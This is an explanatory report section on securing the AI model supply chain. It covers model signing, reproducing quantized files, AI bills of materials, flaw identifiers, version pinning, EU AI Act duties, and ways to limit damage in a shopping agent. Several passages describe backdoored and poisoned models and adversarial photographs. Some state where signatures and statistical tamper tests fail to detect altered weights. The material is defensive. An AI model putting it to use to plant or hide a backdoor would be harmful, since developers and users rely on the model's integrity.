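Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Its instructions use DashCamNet, a perception model for dashboard cameras, as the example. HiddenLayer, a security firm that helped write the specification, says Google's model-sharing site Kaggle is adopting it too.

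Signatures are most useful when a model passes through several parties. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, argue that a download site's security no longer protects a file once somebody copies it to a mirror or a company's internal store. A signature stays with the file. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* describes a 2023 case in which researchers altered a popular open model to spread specific falsehoods and uploaded it to a public site, where it looked legitimate and passed ordinary tests. If the original supplier had signed its model, anyone who checked for that signature would have rejected the copy. But the researchers could have signed the copy themselves, so developers also need to know whose signature to expect.

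A signature can't reveal anything that went wrong before signing. NVIDIA signs its models just before publication. If an insider had poisoned the training data months earlier, as Ye and colleagues imagined for VisualTrap, the backdoored model would still carry a valid signature. Signing also doesn't fix unintended weaknesses, so a doctored photograph can mislead a signed CLIP encoder as easily as an unsigned one.

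Few developers seem to check where their models come from. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that suppliers sign models, but that checking signatures at download is still a manual step. Red Hat ships a tool that can automate this check. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) found that more than 5,000 open-source projects referred to at least one of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public database had flagged as unsafe. They also used 1,156 files to identify recurring patterns in how programs used the flagged models, and none of these patterns included a check of the model's origin.

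Some developers may have checked a model by hand before writing the code, and a check that appears in only a few programs would not show up as a recurring pattern. The sample also includes only projects that used flagged models, so more careful developers are probably under-represented.

### Rebuilding a model to check it

Outsiders would have to repeat a model's training to check it the way they check a reproducible build. In an opinion article in Business Today, three academics say that two runs of the same training procedure give different weights even on identical hardware, so a mismatch proves nothing. Engineers can make some training runs repeatable, though this usually makes them slower. Repeatable training is little help to buyers of a captioning model, because they rarely have the supplier's data or computing power. Repeating the training exactly would also reproduce any backdoor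 that came from poisoned data.

Outsiders can sometimes repeat a later step, the compression (quantization) of a model. Many people run compressed copies, often made by someone other than the original supplier, whose signature doesn't cover them. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed language models on Hugging Face and found that none recorded everything an outsider would need to make an identical file. This is partly because the file format has no field for the software environment in which the publisher compressed the model.

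Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate files from four of the repositories. Using only the information on the model pages, they could not match any file in a common 4-bit format. They also needed to know a compiler setting that affects rounding and, for some models, how strongly the publisher had compressed each part. With these details, they matched seven of eight files exactly on ordinary PC processors and five of eight on Arm processors. Publishers could make such checks much easier by agreeing on one compiler setting that gave identical files on all the platforms tested and barely changed the models' quality.

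Without an exact match, a checker has to decide whether the differences come from harmless rounding or tampering. Liu and Tsai's statistical test could miss scattered changes to about 0.2% of the weights, or 14 million in a model with seven billion. It also failed to detect a targeted change. An exact match is good evidence that nobody tampered with the model during compression, but it provides no evidence that the original weights are safe, because an honest compression of weights with a backdoor would also match.

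### Bills of materials for models

CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for software bills of materials, can now describe models and datasets. People often call the result an AI bill of materials, or AIBOM. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) observe that there is still no broad agreement on the minimum an AIBOM should contain. In its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST also asks organisations to document third-party components, but it does not prescribe a format.

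The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of suggested contents in May, which includes each model's version, hash, known weaknesses and lineage (the earlier models it came from). The list has 48 fields by Friedman and Leiserson's count, and none is mandatory. It supplements the general list for software, which CISA and its partners updated in July with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*.

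Lineage is probably the most useful entry for the shopping agent. If researchers publish an attack on a particular CLIP encoder, a developer with a complete AIBOM can quickly find which components use that encoder or descend from it. The developer would still have to test whether later training had removed the weakness. The entry for known weaknesses is less useful because it lists only those that somebody has found and chosen to write down.

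Anyone who writes an AIBOM without having the model's file should enter "unknown" for its hash, according to the G7 document. A developer who rents a captioner would have to do this, and might have to do the same for its training data, since many of the largest suppliers treat such details as trade secrets. Friedman and Leiserson recommend recording these gaps explicitly. They also suggest that buyers could start by requiring suppliers to know what is in their own products and to answer questions about it, without waiting for agreement on a format.

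Downloaded models often come with little information too. Nearly all the AIBOMs that Erfan and colleagues generated had a filled-in description field, but only 0.22% had a meaningful description instead of placeholder text. The field for intended use was empty in every AIBOM. Since many model cards do discuss intended use, the tool that generated the AIBOMs probably failed to extract it. A linked research paper suggests better documentation. Of the models that linked a paper and named their datasets, 49% stated technical limitations, compared with 7% of models that did neither.

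### Naming a flaw and repairing it

Companies could use the public identifier for Log4Shell to find out which versions of Log4j to look for and which to install instead. In March 2020, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, published a similar note about classifiers trained by gradient descent. CERT/CC warned that an attacker who can influence a classifier's input can make it give the answer they want, and called this "a vulnerability in the algorithm".

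The note covers so many models that it is hard to use. A developer who searched an AIBOM for affected components would match almost every neural network on the list. The note names no suppliers and includes no severity score or specific practical fix. It does say that the harm depends on the system around the classifier, which the supplier of a captioner often doesn't know.

Identifiers are more useful for flaws in a particular file. Protect AI's Insights DB, which Nguyen and colleagues used, attaches warnings to individual models on Hugging Face. It covers models that can run malicious code when loaded, have backdoors in their architecture, or perform unsafe operations while running. None of these categories would cover BadVision's backdoor, which is in the weights of an otherwise normal encoder. If someone discovered such an encoder, though, a database could list its hash.

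Susceptibility to adversarial examples is harder to record because it is a matter of degree. Jia and colleagues' attack, for example, succeeded much more often on some closed models than on others. A database that marks versions only as affected or fixed can't record that difference. Warnings also have little effect unless developers see and act on them. Nguyen and colleagues found 449 code repositories that referred to one flagged text classifier, and 24 models fine-tuned from it.

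Software maintainers can often repair a library by changing a few lines of code, and other people can read the changes. The supplier of a perception model usually has to retrain it, and nobody can tell from the new weights what else the retraining changed. CERT/CC recommends training on adversarial examples, but warns that this makes attacks harder and does not rule them out. Such repairs can also make a model perform worse, as Mesolitica's retraining of Whisper did.

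A developer therefore has to test a repaired model almost as thoroughly as a new one. ETSI, a European standards body, likewise says in its 2025 security requirements for AI (TS 104 223) that developers should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. ETSI also says they should run their own evaluations of any released model they plan to use, and justify in writing any choice of a poorly documented model.

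### Pinning a version

Developers can pin downloaded weights like any other file, but they also have to pin everything else that affects the caption. A new version of the library that shrinks photographs can change what the captioner receives, and a different confidence threshold can change which captions the agent accepts. Business Today gives another example, a vector index, which is valid only for the embedding model that produced it. If the shopping agent's developer changed the embedding model but didn't recompute the vectors for the shop's products, the search would return poor matches without reporting an error.

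Some hosted services let customers choose a dated version, which prevents unannounced changes if the supplier honours the label. The customer can't calculate a hash to confirm that the model is unchanged, and the supplier may eventually retire the version. If the supplier offers only its latest model, the customer can't pin a version and can only send the same stored photographs at intervals to look for changes.

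### What the EU AI Act will require

A contract can give the developer information that testing cannot, such as where the training data came from. Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act will require the company that provides a high-risk AI system and the suppliers of its components to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply with the Act. The company needs this help partly because it has to document the system's architecture, components, training data and testing.

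Shopping agents are unlikely to count as high-risk, but hiring tools do. Suppose a company sells a tool that transcribes job interviews and ranks the candidates, using a speech recogniser rented from a supplier. Their agreement would have to cover what the company needs to know, which could reasonably include error rates for different accents. The Act doesn't list the facts a supplier must provide, and its introductory text says suppliers need not compromise their trade secrets.

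Article 25(4) exempts suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Whisper probably qualifies, because OpenAI released it under such a licence and it only transcribes and translates speech, but a large multimodal model such as Qwen3-VL probably doesn't. If the hiring company downloaded Whisper instead of renting a speech recogniser, it would have the same duties towards regulators, but OpenAI probably wouldn't have to help it meet them.

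Companies will have to wait for these agreements. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, a developer gets only the information that a supplier publishes or agrees to provide, and a small developer has little power to insist on more. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that the G7's voluntary list could help companies meet some of their obligations under the Act.

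### Limiting the damage from a flaw nobody has found

Even if the developer can't rule out a flaw in the captioner, they can limit the damage. Suppose a seller's doctored photograph makes the captioner describe a grey blanket as red. If the agent can spend at most $40 per order and can deliver only to the customer's saved address, the likely result is one unwanted blanket, which the customer can return. If the agent can also change the address and spend without limit, the same wrong caption could be part of a much more expensive attack.

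The captioner needs even fewer permissions than the agent because it only has to receive a picture and return a line of text. The developer can run a downloaded captioner without internet access, passwords or permission to change files, and Infosecurity Magazine recommends similar restrictions. These restrictions would limit the damage from malicious code in the model's files, but they can't prevent a wrong caption.

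**Confirming costly actions.** A confirmation is useful only if its content doesn't come from the model that may be wrong. If the agent asks, "Shall I buy the red blanket for $20?", it is repeating the model's caption, and the customer will probably agree. The agent should show the seller's photograph and the price from the shop's page. Qian and Kang's price check worked because it used separate evidence.

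Voice agents can make this mistake less obviously, by using the same speech recogniser to hear both a request and its confirmation. If the hospital receptionist wrongly hears a request to cancel an appointment and asks the caller to confirm it, the recogniser may also mishear the caller's "no". Asking the caller to press a key or reply to a text message avoids the recogniser. If an agent asks for confirmation too often, people will start agreeing without reading, so the developer should reserve it for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse.

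**Using a second encoder.** The shopping agent could also compare captions from two models with different encoders and ask the customer when they disagree. This would miss many ordinary mistakes and transferred attacks by dishonest sellers, because different encoders often fail on the same pictures. It should work better against a planted backdoor, such as one from a dishonest supplier, because an attacker who altered one supplier's encoder usually can't alter another's. The developer would first need to check that the two encoders don't descend from the same altered model, and the lineage in an AIBOM could help with this.

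**Staging and testing updates.** Before switching to a new captioner, the developer can run it alongside the old one for a week without letting the agent act on the new captions. The developer can then inspect the photographs that the two describe differently and let the new captioner handle a small share of orders. With a hosted service, this is possible only if the supplier keeps both versions available.

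The developer should also keep regression tests, which are stored inputs to rerun after every change. For the shopping agent, these should include photographs it has misread before and photographs altered with a current attack. The tests should cover the upload step, the caption and the agent's final choice. Neither these tests nor the trial period is likely to expose a backdoor.

Some mistakes will reach customers anyway. If the developer stores each photograph with its caption and the captioner's version, then when a customer returns a blanket because it is the wrong colour, the developer can run the photograph again and see whether the captioner or another part of the agent made the mistake. A developer who has downloaded the captioner's weights can also go back to an earlier version if returns rise after an update.

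Apart from Qian and Kang's price check and Wu and colleagues' comparison of captions, the case for these measures rests mainly on reasoning and on experience with other software. Developers can't tell how much a measure will reduce successful attacks on their own agent without testing it.

### Three ways to supply the shopping agent

The developer can rent a captioner, download one, or buy a multimodal model that processes the photographs with its own encoder. The table assumes that the seller of the multimodal model provides access to it but not its weights.

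| Form of supply | What the developer can check before purchase | What the developer can watch in use | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted captioner | Accuracy on ordinary and doctored photographs, if the terms allow such tests; whether the supplier offers fixed versions | Changes in the captions of stored photographs; returns of wrongly coloured blankets | The encoder and training data, unless the supplier discloses them; whether the supplier always runs the model it names; whether there is a backdoor |
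| Open-weight captioner | Accuracy, including under white-box attack; the signature, if there is one; the code; the result of a backdoor scan | Captions and returns; unusual internal vectors; new reports of flaws in the captioner or its encoder | Often, where the training data came from; whether a backdoor escaped the scan; what attackers have found using their own copies |
| Encoder inside a bought model | Accuracy of the whole model; the encoder's origin, if the seller discloses it; whether attacks made on public encoders transfer | Changes in the agent's choices on stored pages; returns | How much of a public encoder's weakness survived later training; whether the encoder or the language model caused a mistake; whether there is a backdoor |

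With the bought model, the developer also loses the caption as a record of what the agent saw. They can ask the model to describe each photograph before it chooses a blanket and store the description. That would help them investigate returns, but the model may not have based its choice on what it wrote.
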